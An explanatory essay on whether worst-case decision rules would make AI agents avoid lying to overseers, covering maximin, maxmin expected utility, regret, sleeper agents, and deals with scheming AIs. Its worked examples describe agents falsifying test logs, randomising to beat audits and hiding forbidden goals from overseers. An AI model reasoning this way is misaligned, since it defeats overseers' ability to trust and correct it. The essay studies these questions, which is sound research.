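# Worst-case reasoning and the fear of being caught lying in AI agents

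## The argument that a worst-case reasoner would not lie

A worst-case reasoner chooses under uncertainty by considering how badly each option could turn out and taking the one whose worst result is least bad. Civil engineers do something similar when they design a bridge for the heaviest load it may ever carry, and several mathematical theories of learning describe artificial agents that reason this way. An AI system that could gain by lying to its supervisors also risks being caught. If the system judges each option by its worst result, and being exposed as a liar is the worst result of all, then it seems the system should never lie, however much it could gain from a successful lie.

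### Agents, overseers and lies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, observes what follows, receives a reward (a number that scores the result) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent does not know in advance how the world will respond to its actions, so it works from hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world might respond, and may leave some matters open. In most theories, the agent also has a prior, a starting probability for each hypothesis, which it revises as it observes more.

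A lie here is a statement that an agent believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. For example, an agent that tests software lies if it believes that three tests failed but reports that all of them passed so that an engineer will release the software. The agent's overseer is the person, institution or program that checks its conduct and can punish it, and might be an engineer who reruns some of the tests. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used a broader definition on its *Alignment Science Blog* in 2025. It counted any statement that the model itself believes is false as a lie, but noted that everyday usage typically adds an intent to deceive. This section includes that intent because the argument concerns an agent that benefits from its overseer's false beliefs, whereas a chatbot voicing a villain in a story isn't trying to benefit from deceiving anyone.

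*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines deception as the ability to mislead in order to achieve one's goals, which an agent can do without lying. For example, it can choose actions that fit several possible goals, so that an observer cannot tell which one it is pursuing. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls this dissimulation.

A lie's detection probability is the chance that the overseer discovers and punishes it. The sanction is the reward, trust, or continued operation that the agent then loses. Conduct is legible if an overseer can easily check its reasons and effects. The testing agent behaves legibly if it attaches the full log and the commands that reproduce it, and less legibly if it sends only a one-line verdict, even a true one.

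### Why some theorists plan for the worst

The textbook learner is Bayesian. It assigns probabilities to its hypotheses, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. The best-known guarantees for such a learner assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. That assumption fails in the real world, which contains the agent's own hardware, other programs as complex as the agent, and people who try to anticipate what it will do. The agent has to compute with every hypothesis it holds, so each one must be simpler than the agent, and a full description of the world could not be that simple. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a worst-case theory called infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, made a version of this point that applies directly to overseers.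 She said that if something in the environment can predict the agent, the agent cannot also predict it, because that would create a self-referential paradox.

A learner whose hypotheses are all false can keep making bad predictions. Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. The learner assumes an ordinary biased coin. After seven flips it has seen five heads, and the standard formula, (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. The next eight flips are all tails. By the end of that run the estimate favours tails, but the next sixteen flips are all heads.

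In Gelb's other example, a powerful predictor called Omega will ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is as likely to be yes as no. Bob can decline to bet on his answer, or bet and win $1.10 if he is right and lose $1 if he is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his own answer has no influence on the true one, so he expects to gain five cents by betting. But Omega foresees which questions Bob would get wrong and asks one of those whenever it can. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both questions, which happens one time in four, so on average he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10, or 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, who reasons from worst cases, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses its question. However she might bet, some pattern of choices would make her lose on average, so she declines.

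An overseer who decides which reports to audit is in much the same position as Omega. Even if an agent knows that the overseer checks one report in fifty, it may be wrong to put the risk of being caught in any particular lie at 2 per cent, because the overseer may be good at guessing which reports to check.

Ingrid's situation involves Knightian uncertainty, meaning the agent can't assign it a single probability. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that ordinary learners are least reliable when dealing with predictors, people, institutions and other AI systems, since all of these may respond to how the agent is disposed to behave as well as to what it does. If the truth is among the possibilities the agent left open, planning for the worst ensures that it will do at least as well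 on average as it calculated. Their program is the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, but it handles only small one-shot problems, so worst-case learners of this family are still mostly theoretical.

### The worry and the reply

An agent that maximises expected reward will lie when the expected penalty is low enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a capable agent that wants to preserve itself, and whose goals conflict with those of its operators, could see a large benefit in hiding its intentions until it can escape their control. The paper adds that better lie detection may not help much, because it may select for the systems that hide best. The LessWrong essay *behaviorist rl reward functions lead to scheming* makes the narrower claim that training would shape an AI to want to escape control whenever it was confident of not getting caught.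 The essay does not claim that an AI would ever have that confidence.

The reply is that a worst-case reasoner never treats the risk of exposure as a price worth paying. It has four premises:

1. The agent ranks its options by their worst case.
2. It cannot rule out that the overseer will detect a lie.
3. Exposure as a liar is worse for the agent than anything honesty can bring.
4. Avoiding that outcome calls for honest, legible conduct.

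If the agent cannot rule out detection, the worst case of any lie is at least as bad as exposure. If exposure is also worse than anything honesty can bring, every honest option has a better worst case than every lie, so an agent that ranks options by their worst cases will be honest. The premise about legible conduct matters because the overseer may mistake an honest agent for a liar, and punish it, if nobody can check its claims. A worst-case reasoner has to count that risk and can remove it by showing its work. The agent will therefore not only avoid lying but also want the overseer to be able to check what it says.

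No published work seems to set out all four premises together, so this form of the argument is a reconstruction. Michael Cohen, who designed a pessimistic learning agent with Marcus Hutter, comes closest to making it. In *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen imagines an adversary that builds a model of the world for the agent to train in. The adversary makes the agent's rewards as low as it can, but the model must fit the agent's past observations almost as well as the best available model does. If every lie in the training data received the lowest possible reward, the adversary can choose a model in which every lie always receives it, including subtle lies that no human has ever had to deal with. Cohen concludes that the agent will not lie, even if in the most likely model overseers punish only the lies they recognise. In Cohen's version the heavy penalty for lying comes from the training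 data, whereas the reconstruction assumes it, and Cohen does not go on to claim that the agent would seek out ways to make itself easy to check.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an earlier post on the same agent, gives an informal version of the argument that is about seizing power rather than lying. In its example, an advanced agent on a computer in Oxford considers two explanations for its reward. The reward could come from the satisfaction of its human operators or from the keys that someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that gives enough weight to the keyboard theory would take over the world, if it could, to make sure the right keys were pressed. A sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers the satisfaction theory, predicts that a takeover would leave the operators dissatisfied, and acts cautiously.

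Two related proposals share the four-premise argument's idea of making failure bad for the AI. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, describes an agent that cannot inspect part of its own scoring function and loses points whenever it learns something about that part. If it tries to deceive people and fails, they correct it, and the correction teaches it about the hidden part. Garcia argues that unless such an agent is certain it can deceive people, a large enough penalty makes honesty the better strategy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) notes that an AI with goals hostile to ours may have little to lose by rebelling. It proposes that developers commit to paying AIs for their service, so that an AI would forfeit all future payments if it rebelled and failed. Garcia's agent, though, still weighs the penalty by its probability, which makes a large difference.

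### One lie, two ways of choosing

A small example shows the difference. An agent gets 10 for an honest report, 100 for a lie that succeeds and −100 for a lie the overseer catches. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used these payoffs in a game for language models.

Write *p* for the detection probability. The expected value of lying is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 100 − 200*p*,

and this exceeds the 10 for honesty whenever *p* is below 0.45. In general the threshold is the extra gain from a successful lie divided by the gap between success and exposure: (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. An agent that maximises expected value lies below the threshold and reports honestly above it.

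An agent that follows maximin, the simplest of several worst-case rules, judges each option only by its worst possible outcome. For honesty that is 10, the only possible outcome. The worst outcome of lying is −100, as long as detection is possible at all.

| Detection probability | Expected value of the lie | Expected-value maximiser | Agent that looks only at the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
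| 0 | 100 | lies | lies |
| 0.01 | 98 | lies | honest |
| 0.20 | 60 | lies | honest |
| 0.45 | 10 | indifferent | honest |
| 0.60 | −20 | honest | honest |

The last column changes only once, between zero and the smallest positive number.

Suppose next that the prize for a successful lie rises from 100 to 1,000. The expected-value maximiser's threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.9, so it will now lie even if the overseer catches four lies in five. At a prize of 10,000 the threshold is about 0.99. The maximin agent still tells the truth, because it compares only the worst outcomes, which remain −100 for lying and 10 for honesty. Exposure is a *dominant deterrent* for this agent, meaning that the fear of exposure determines its choice however large the gain from lying.

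A dominant deterrent uses a single penalty that works for every prize, and a heavy penalty is not enough to create one for an agent that maximises expected value. Garcia is right that for any given prize, and any chance of detection above zero, some penalty is large enough. With a prize of 100 and a detection probability of 0.01, the penalty has to be more than 8,900. With a prize of 1,000, it has to be more than 98,000. The overseer therefore has to know the largest prize the agent will ever meet and set the penalty to match.

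Pessimistic beliefs do not make an agent a worst-case reasoner either. Xu and colleagues describe a "structurally pessimistic" agent, which cannot believe that the risk of detection is low. If its estimate of the risk never falls below 0.9, then with the original payoffs the most it can expect from a lie is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80. It therefore reports honestly, and would do so even if no one were watching. But if the reward for a successful lie rises to 10,000 and the agent puts the risk at 0.9, the expected value of lying is 910, so it lies. The agent still accepts a likely punishment when the reward is large enough.

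The size of the sanction hardly matters to the maximin agent. If a caught lie still brought in 9, one point less than honesty, it would report honestly, while the expected-value maximiser would lie until the probability of detection reached about 99 per cent. If a caught lie brought in 11, the maximin agent would lie every time.

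## Which worst case the agent considers

The argument's first premise is that the agent ranks its options by their worst case. Decision theorists have developed several rules that roughly fit this description, and an agent that stays honest under one of them may lie under another, even with the same payoffs and information about its overseer.

### The worst outcome and the worst probability

Maximin is usually named after the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers a statistician who has to act without knowing which probability distribution produces the data. For each possible distribution, the statistician works out a procedure's expected loss, including the cost of gathering the data, and then chooses the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. The worst case is therefore the distribution with the largest expected loss, not the worst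 single outcome. Wald thought this rule reasonable when the statistician has no prior over the distributions or does not know what it is.

This distinction changes the worst case of lying. If the agent lists two possibilities, that the overseer detects the lie and that the overseer does not, the worst case is −100, and the agent follows maximin over outcomes, as in the earlier table. The agent could instead list the detection probabilities it takes seriously and calculate the expected value of lying under each. The worst case is then −100 only if the list includes a detection probability of 1. If the highest probability on the list is 0.6, the worst case is −20.

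The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this second approach into a theory of individual choice, maxmin expected utility. Their *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that became a journal article in 1989, starts from a puzzle Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mixture for either colour. No single probability can explain this, because someone who prefers the known urn for both colours must think that red and black each have less than an even chance in the other urn, yet the two chances have to add up to one.

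Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person has too little information to settle on one probability, considers a whole set of them, and values each bet at its lowest expected utility. If the unknown urn might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on either colour there is worth $40, against $50 for the known urn (counting utility in dollars). In general the value of an option *f* is

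*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E<sub>*P*</sub>[*u*(*f*)],

where *C* is the set of admissible probabilities and *u* measures how good each result is for the agent. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that any agent whose preferences meet five conditions behaves as if it used this formula. Three of the conditions are standard, such as having a consistent ranking of all the options. The other two are less common. Under certainty-independence, mixing two options in the same proportion with a guaranteed result never changes which of them the agent prefers. Uncertainty aversion requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Infra-Bayesian agents use a relative of the rule, averaging over hypotheses and assuming the worst within each.

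In the running example, the expected value of lying is 100 − 200*p*, where *p* is the probability of detection. This value falls as *p* rises, so the worst case is always the highest admissible probability, and the rest of the range has no effect. If the range runs from 0.02 to 0.6, the worst value of lying is 100 − 120 = −20. This is less than the 10 the agent gets for reporting honestly, so it reports honestly. If the range stops at 0.4, the worst value is 100 − 80 = 20, which is more than 10, so the agent lies.

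Too little pessimism in the rule did not cause that lie. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper that builds on Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every admissible probability, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's.

By that standard, lying is objectively rational when the top of the range is 0.4, since every probability in the range favours it. When the range runs from 0.02 to 0.6, some probabilities favour lying and others favour honesty, and the agent chooses honesty only because of the pessimistic rule. The rule changes the decision only when the range includes probabilities on both sides of 0.45.

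A large enough prize will also make this cautious agent lie. If the highest detection probability it considers is 0.6, it lies once a successful lie brings in more than 175, because 0.4 × 175 − 0.6 × 100 = 10, the payoff from honesty. When choosing between one honest report and one lie, the agent makes the same choice as an expected-value maximiser that believes the detection probability is 0.6. It will refuse every prize only if the possibilities it considers include certain detection.

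Even that may not be enough to stop the agent from lying if it can toss a coin. Suppose it can falsify either of two test logs, and the overseer will check exactly one of them, but the agent doesn't know which. Getting away with the lie is worth 150 and being caught is worth −100. If the agent chooses a particular log to falsify, the overseer may be certain to check that one, so the worst expected value is −100. But if the agent lets a coin decide, the chance of detection is one half whichever log the overseer checks. The expected value is then 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 25, so the agent lies. An agent that follows maximin over outcomes would still refuse, because it could be caught however the coin lands. Tossing a coin also doesn't help the agent if the overseer can predict the result.

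### Giving the best case some weight

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for situations in which the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, the agent scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. With a weight *w* on the worst outcome, the score of the lie is

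100 × (1 − *w*) − 100 × *w* = 100 − 200*w*.

The agent is honest if *w*, the weight it puts on the worst outcome, is above 0.45. The formula is the same as the one for expected value, but *w* describes the agent's temperament, not how often the overseer catches liars. Setting *w* to 1 gives maximin. At any lower weight, a large enough prize will make the agent lie. At a weight of 0.99, for example, it lies once the prize exceeds 10,900.

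Hurwicz found conditions that force an agent to use one of the rules that depend only on an option's best and worst outcomes. The main conditions concern complete ignorance. It must not matter to the agent which possibilities carry which payoffs, or whether it treats two possibilities as one when each option has the same payoff in both. If the agent also ranks options consistently and weakly prefers options that do better in every possibility, it must be indifferent between any two options with the same best and worst outcomes.

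Suppose an overseer will open one of fifty files. Opening any of 49 files would expose one lie, while only one particular file would expose another. A completely ignorant agent must rate the two lies equally, so the overseer gains nothing by making more of the files incriminating. Most people would say the second lie is safer. But if the agent must also prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better, the conditions contradict one another. Complete ignorance may be too strong an assumption for an agent that knows anything about how its overseer works.

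### Minimising regret

The statistician Leonard Savage objected to maximin because it can make evidence useless. In his example (Savage 1972, *Foundations of Statistics*), a man suspects that his ladder is defective. Buying a new one loses him 1 unit whether or not the old one is sound. Using the old one gains him 1 unit if it is sound and loses him 10 if it is defective. Maximin requires him to throw the old ladder away, no matter how many tests suggest it is sound, as long as those tests could be wrong.

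Savage's alternative, minimax regret, compares each result with the best the agent could have done had it known the facts. The difference is the regret, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the running example:

| Option | Regret if nobody detects lies | Regret if the overseer detects lies | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 100 − 10 = 90 | 0 | 90 |
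| Lie | 0 | 10 − (−100) = 110 | 110 |

Minimax regret favours honesty here, because the largest possible regret is 90 from honesty and 110 from lying. If the sanction is only −50, the largest regret from lying falls to 60 and the agent lies. A maximin agent still reports honestly, because −50 is worse than the 10 it gets from honesty. With two options and two possibilities, minimax regret makes the same choice as maximising expected value with a detection probability of one half, so it isn't especially pessimistic.

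The rule can also be applied to a range of probabilities, where it can lead to the opposite choice from maxmin expected utility. With the earlier range of 0.02 to 0.6, an honest agent gives up 96 − 10 = 86 if the true probability is 0.02, and a liar gives up 10 − (−20) = 30 if it is 0.6. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret therefore lies, while an agent that follows maxmin expected utility is honest.

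These comparisons assume that the agent cannot randomise, but Savage allowed randomisation. If the agent lies with probability *q*, its expected regret is 90(1 − *q*) when nobody detects lies and 110*q* when the overseer does. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so an agent that can randomise will lie 45 per cent of the time. Raising the sanction lowers this percentage, but never to zero.

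Regret also depends on which other options are available, an objection that Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Suppose the agent could also tell a bolder lie, worth 150 if it succeeds and −200 if the overseer detects it. The largest regret from honesty rises to 140, because the agent could have gained 150 from the bolder lie. The largest regret is still 110 for the original lie and is 210 for the bolder one. The agent therefore switches from honesty to the original lie, even though the only change was the addition of an option it does not choose. Savage replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. He considered it a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot settle on probabilities.

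### Harsanyi's objection

An agent that uses maximin over outcomes will refuse to lie for any prize, because the rule ignores how likely detection is. The economist John Harsanyi thought that ignoring probabilities made maximin irrational. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) criticises the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule to derive principles of justice. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death. Under maximin, the New Yorker should therefore take the dull job, however safe the flight and however good the other job. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a street or drive over a bridge.

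An AI agent that followed maximin would run into the same problem at work, and it would be of little use even though it was honest. Suppose installing a software update is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it takes a service down, while keeping the old version is worth 10. These payoffs match those of the lie, so the agent would refuse to install the update even if such updates failed only one time in a thousand.

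Remote dangers can also remove the deterrent. If the agent cannot rule out a fire that destroys its server and gives it a payoff of −1,000 whatever it reports, honesty and lying have the same worst outcome, and maximin no longer favours either. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that when the payoffs in some circumstances are always lower than in all others, an agent can ignore those circumstances without violating the standard axioms behind maximin. An agent that ignores the fire again compares −100 with 10.

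Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where it does about as well as maximising expected value. Honesty meets this condition when the probability of detection is 0.6. When the probability is 0.01, lying has an expected value of 98, which is 88 more than honesty. On Harsanyi's view, then, the fear of exposure is irrational when detection is unlikely and an ordinary agent would lie, which is exactly when the argument relies on that fear.

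Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that the New Yorker knows a good deal about the safety of flying. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that when information is missing, any choice of a single probability is arbitrary, and that admitting this can be more rational than pretending otherwise. An agent whose overseer decides what to check, and may change the method, is closer to that situation than an airline passenger is.

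Maxmin expected utility can treat the two situations differently. If updates fail at most once in a thousand times, the worst expected value of installing one is 99.8, so the agent installs it. The same agent may know so little about its overseer that it considers detection probabilities as high as 0.6, so it reports honestly. This seems the best answer to Harsanyi, but it makes the agent's honesty depend on its ignorance, because the agent will lie if evidence lowers the top of that range to 0.4.

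Savage's more modest defence of minimax regret was that a person may reasonably prefer a small, known limit on what he can lose, even when a friend with a good tip recommends something else. In the running example the limit isn't small, because the agent can lose 90 by being honest and 110 by lying. With a sanction of −10,000 the figures are 90 and 10,010, and his defence looks much stronger because 90 is small by comparison.

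### Turning the pessimism down

A related complaint is that maximin offers no way to be somewhat less pessimistic. An obvious remedy is Hurwicz's rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, but this is crude. The software update and the lie have the same best and worst outcomes, so they get the same score at any weight, and any weight that lets the agent install the update also lets it lie.

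The range of probabilities in maxmin expected utility is a better way to adjust the agent's pessimism, because it can be narrow for software failures and wide for overseers. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a parameter with a similar function. Hurwicz's idea is a special case of maxmin expected utility if the agent applies it to expected values instead of outcomes. As the probability of detection rises from 0.02 to 0.6, the expected value of the lie falls from 96 to −20, and weighting the two ends equally gives 38. An agent that followed maxmin expected utility with a top of 0.31, halfway along the range, would also value the lie at 38. Reducing the weight on the worst end therefore has the same effect as lowering the highest detection probability the agent considers. In this example, the agent starts to lie when that weight drops below about 0.74.

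The theory does not determine how wide the range should be. A narrow range might reflect good evidence about the overseer or a designer's preference for bold agents, and an observer cannot tell which from the agent's choices alone.

### Dangers the agent has not thought of

All of these rules take the worst case from a list, and the agent can only list what it has thought of. A chess program searches for its opponent's strongest reply on the board, but its search does not cover the possibility that the opponent has read its files.

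Suppose an agent knows of two ways its overseer might detect a lie. Rerunning the tests would expose it with a probability of at most 0.1, and comparing the logs would expose it with a probability of at most 0.2. The agent concludes that the total probability of detection is at most 0.3, values the lie at 40 or more, and tells it. But the overseer also has a second program that reads the agent's working notes, so the true probability of detection is 0.8 and the lie is worth −60 on average. The agent was far too optimistic because its worst case included only the detection methods it knew about.

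Maximin over outcomes handles this problem better because the agent only has to recognise that exposure is possible, not how it might happen. An agent using maxmin expected utility could add some probability for unknown methods of detection, but it would have little basis for choosing how much. In this example, it would still lie if it added 0.1 but would be honest if it added 0.2.

### Where detection is decisive

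The rules differ most clearly when the payoffs change. The table below uses a probability range from 0.02 to 0.6 for maxmin expected utility and a weight of three-quarters on the worst outcome for Hurwicz's rule. Regret is calculated over outcomes, assuming the agent does not randomise between actions.

| Rule | Running example | Prize of 1,000 | Sanction of −50 | Software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
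| Maximin over outcomes | honest | honest | honest | refuses |
| Maxmin expected utility | honest | lies | indifferent | installs |
| Hurwicz | honest | lies | honest | refuses |
| Minimax regret | honest | lies | lies | refuses |

Under maximin over outcomes, the mere possibility of exposure outweighs any prize. The same is true under maxmin expected utility if the agent thinks detection may be certain and cannot randomise. Otherwise, maxmin expected utility and Hurwicz's rule only give exposure more weight, and a large enough prize outweighs it. Minimax regret does not always give exposure more weight, since it can recommend a lie that an expected-value maximiser would avoid. For instance, with the original payoffs and a detection probability of 0.48, the expected-value maximiser is honest, but an agent that minimises regret and can randomise lies 45 per cent of the time.

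## Whether being caught is worse than anything honesty can bring

Nearly every calculation so far has assumed a guaranteed 10 for the honest report. The argument's third premise depends on that guarantee, or something close to it. No sanction for lying, however severe, gives a worst-case reasoner a reason to tell the truth if telling the truth could turn out just as badly.

### When the truth is costly

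The software-testing agent might have to make three kinds of report. In the first, it has found a bug that someone else introduced, and an honest report brings it 10 whatever the overseer does. In the second, the agent has deleted some of the test data by mistake. If it admits this, the overseer may thank it and give it the usual 10, or may take away its access to the data, which leaves it with −60. In the third, the overseer asks what the agent is trying to achieve, and the true answer is a goal for which the overseer would shut it down or retrain it. The agent then loses 100, as it would if caught lying about the goal, because either way the overseer learns of the goal and acts on it. The overseer has understood the report correctly in this case, although overseers can also punish honest agents by mistake.

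| What the agent has to report | Worst result of honesty | Worst result of lying | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's bug | 10 | −100 | honest |
| Its own error | −60 | −100 | honest |
| A forbidden goal | −100 | −100 | indifferent |

The third premise, that being caught is worse than anything honesty can bring, holds for other people's bugs and the agent's own mistakes but fails for the forbidden goal. The margin is smaller for the agent's own mistakes than for the bugs. With a sanction of −50, a maximin agent would still report other people's bugs but would lie about its own mistakes. A heavier sanction would make the premise hold for the forbidden goal, but only if the overseer can do something worse to a liar than shut it down. Otherwise, the overseer cannot punish lying about the goal more severely than admitting it.

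Maxmin expected utility favors lying sooner as the outcome of honesty gets worse. Suppose the agent is sure that admitting its error will give it a payoff of −60. It then lies if 100 − 200*p* is greater than −60 at the highest detection probability it considers, which means if that probability is below 0.8. The threshold was 0.45 for the bug, where honesty was worth 10. An agent whose range runs from 0.02 to 0.6 therefore reports the bug but lies about the error. It also lies about the forbidden goal, as would any such agent whose highest detection probability is below 1.

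Present training methods may put AI systems in the third situation. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that training has typically given low reward to models for confessing to misalignment, meaning goals that their developers did not intend. A model may have learned to avoid such confessions by reflex, or may reasonably suspect that it is still in training and that the question is another test. Finnveden's example is Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately gave a hidden harmful behaviour. During training, test prompts triggered the behaviour up to 15 per cent of the time. Training penalised this, and the models stopped showing the behaviour in response to those prompts but still retained it.

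Confessing could leave even an AI with some benevolent aims worse off. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI that exposes itself as a villain invites its developers to modify it or withhold it from use. It then loses the chance to do the good it might have done.

### Breaking the tie

Since maximin is indifferent about the forbidden goal, the agent needs another way to decide. The usual tie-breaker is weak dominance. One option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every possibility and better in at least one. Suppose the agent is sure that the overseer will shut it down if it tells the truth:

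| Option | Overseer would detect a lie | Overseer would not detect a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | −100 | −100 |
| Lie | −100 | 100 |

Lying now weakly dominates honesty, because it does no worse if the overseer detects the lie and better if not. The maximin agent therefore lies for any payoff above −100, however likely detection is, as long as it is not certain. When honesty was safe, the agent refused to lie for any prize, however unlikely detection was.

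Lying dominates honesty only if the agent rules out forgiveness for a true answer. If the overseer might forgive a true answer and give the usual reward of 10, honesty does better in one case, when the overseer is forgiving and would also have detected the lie. Neither option then dominates, and their worst results are still tied at −100. An agent that broke ties by comparing the next-worst results would still lie, because the next-worst result is 100 for lying and only 10 for honesty.

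Economists sometimes break such ties in favour of honesty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied when offenders will report their own offences, and followed the convention that people who are indifferent tell the truth. The convention does little harm in their model, because the authority can remove the indifference by making the penalty for self-reporters slightly smaller. The same remedy would work on a maximin agent. Honesty would again have the better worst case if the overseer could guarantee a truthful agent even a slightly better outcome, such as −99 instead of −100.

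### Declining to answer

An agent can say that it would rather not answer, instead of telling the truth or lying. Suppose the overseer then gives the job to another system, a small loss that leaves the agent with a payoff of −10.

| What the agent has to report | Worst result of honesty | Worst result of lying | Worst result of declining | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's bug | 10 | −100 | −10 | honest |
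| Its own error | −60 | −100 | −10 | declines |
| A forbidden goal | −100 | −100 | −10 | declines |

Fear of being caught still prevents the lie, but it leads to silence instead of honesty in the two cases where the overseer most needs to know the truth. It prevents lying less reliably in an agent that follows maxmin expected utility. Such an agent prefers silence to lying only if the highest detection probability it considers is above 0.55, so the agent with a range up to 0.6 stays silent and one with a range up to 0.4 lies.

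Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that secretly work against their developers. It draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained wars between rational states partly by the information each side withholds. A scheming AI has reason to disclose nothing until it is confident that people will not use the disclosure against it, which may keep it from negotiating at all. The risk is also uneven, because people keep whatever the AI tells them, while the AI by default forgets the conversation.

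An overseer could try to force an answer by punishing silence. If declining has a payoff of −80, the agent admits its error, because −60 is now the best worst case, but it still declines to reveal the forbidden goal. If declining has a certain payoff of −100, all three options have the same worst case when the agent is asked about the goal, and lying weakly dominates the other two. A penalty that makes the agent admit mistakes can therefore also lead it to lie about its goals.

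Declining to answer can also expose the agent. If only agents with something to hide decline, the overseer can treat every refusal as an admission, and the worst result of declining falls to −100. For silence to protect anyone, agents with nothing to hide would have to decline too. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research suggests a similar arrangement in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026). Developers would instruct every AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned, and to claim at the end that it is aligned unless it really is misaligned and accepts the deal. The developers would then learn nothing from the negotiation about an AI that turned the deal down. Its closing claim would not be a lie in the sense used here, because nobody would expect the developers to believe it. Pan also suggests giving the AI a private place to reason, provided it can verify that the place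 is private.

### What a promise of leniency is worth

The overseer could instead make honesty safer by promising that an agent that reveals a forbidden goal will get the usual 10. Let *c* be the probability that the overseer keeps this promise, and suppose that a broken promise means shutdown. The expected value of telling the truth is

10*c* − 100(1 − *c*) = 110*c* − 100.

At *c* = 0.99, the expected value of honesty is 8.9, almost as good as a guaranteed 10. But for an agent that follows maximin over outcomes, the worst result of honesty is still −100, so a promise that the overseer will almost certainly keep is worth no more to it than one that the overseer will almost certainly break. The promise matters only if the agent can rule out that it is false. The drawback of an agent that treats a one per cent risk of detection as decisive is that it treats a one per cent risk of betrayal the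 same way.

An agent that follows maxmin expected utility can have some doubt about *c* and still choose the truth. If it considers detection probabilities up to 0.6, the lie is worth −20, and the truth is worth more than that if the lowest value of *c* it considers is above about 0.73. The truth is also worth more than silence, which is worth −10, if that lowest value is above about 0.82.

*Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering more generous terms when an AI doubts the promise, though it warns that implausibly high offers may be harder to believe. If the agent thinks *c* could be as low as 0.5, the overseer has to promise more than 80 to make telling the truth better for the agent than staying silent. No sum is large enough for the maximin agent. In the discussion under *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, someone replying to a sceptical reader concedes that AIs should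 always give some credence to being deceived, but argues that a high enough chance of payment makes cooperation worth the risk, which applies only to an agent willing to take that risk.

Forethought, in its work on risk-averse AIs, favours small payments because developers can build a long record of making them, and because an AI will recognise that they are cheap to make. Both the record and the low cost could raise the lowest value of *c* that an agent takes seriously. Pan prefers payments that arrive soon, that the AI can verify and that nobody can take back.

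The payment also has to depend on the disclosure. Suppose a developer pays the agent 95 before it answers and lets it keep the money whatever it says. The worst result of honesty is now −5, but the worst result of silence has risen to 85, so the agent still says nothing. An independent foundation could hold the money and release it once the agent had told the truth, which is close to what *Making deals with early schemers* proposes. The agent would then have to trust the foundation more than the developer, and it would still have to believe that the foundation exists.

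Pan argues that an AI can set aside the possibility that everything it perceives is fake, since nothing it did would help it then. That reasoning doesn't cover the case where the world is real but a promise is false, because the AI would have done better to keep quiet.

### Proposals for honesty towards AI systems

Two recent proposals try to make such promises believable. Finnveden's essay, Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), recommends three commitments that a developer could adopt separately or together:

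- The developer would not deceive AIs about deals. It would list the situations in which honest negotiation matters most, such as paying an AI to reveal its goals or to stop deliberately underperforming, and would neither lie in those situations nor stage fake ones.
- It would choose a particular string of text, an "honesty string", and never lie to a model that has the string in front of it, except that falsehoods may appear beside it in the mass of text used for early training. It would filter the string out of what ordinary users type.
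- It would compensate AIs that harmed their own interests by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them about the choice. Because it might learn of the help only years later, it would save the models so that it could pay them then.

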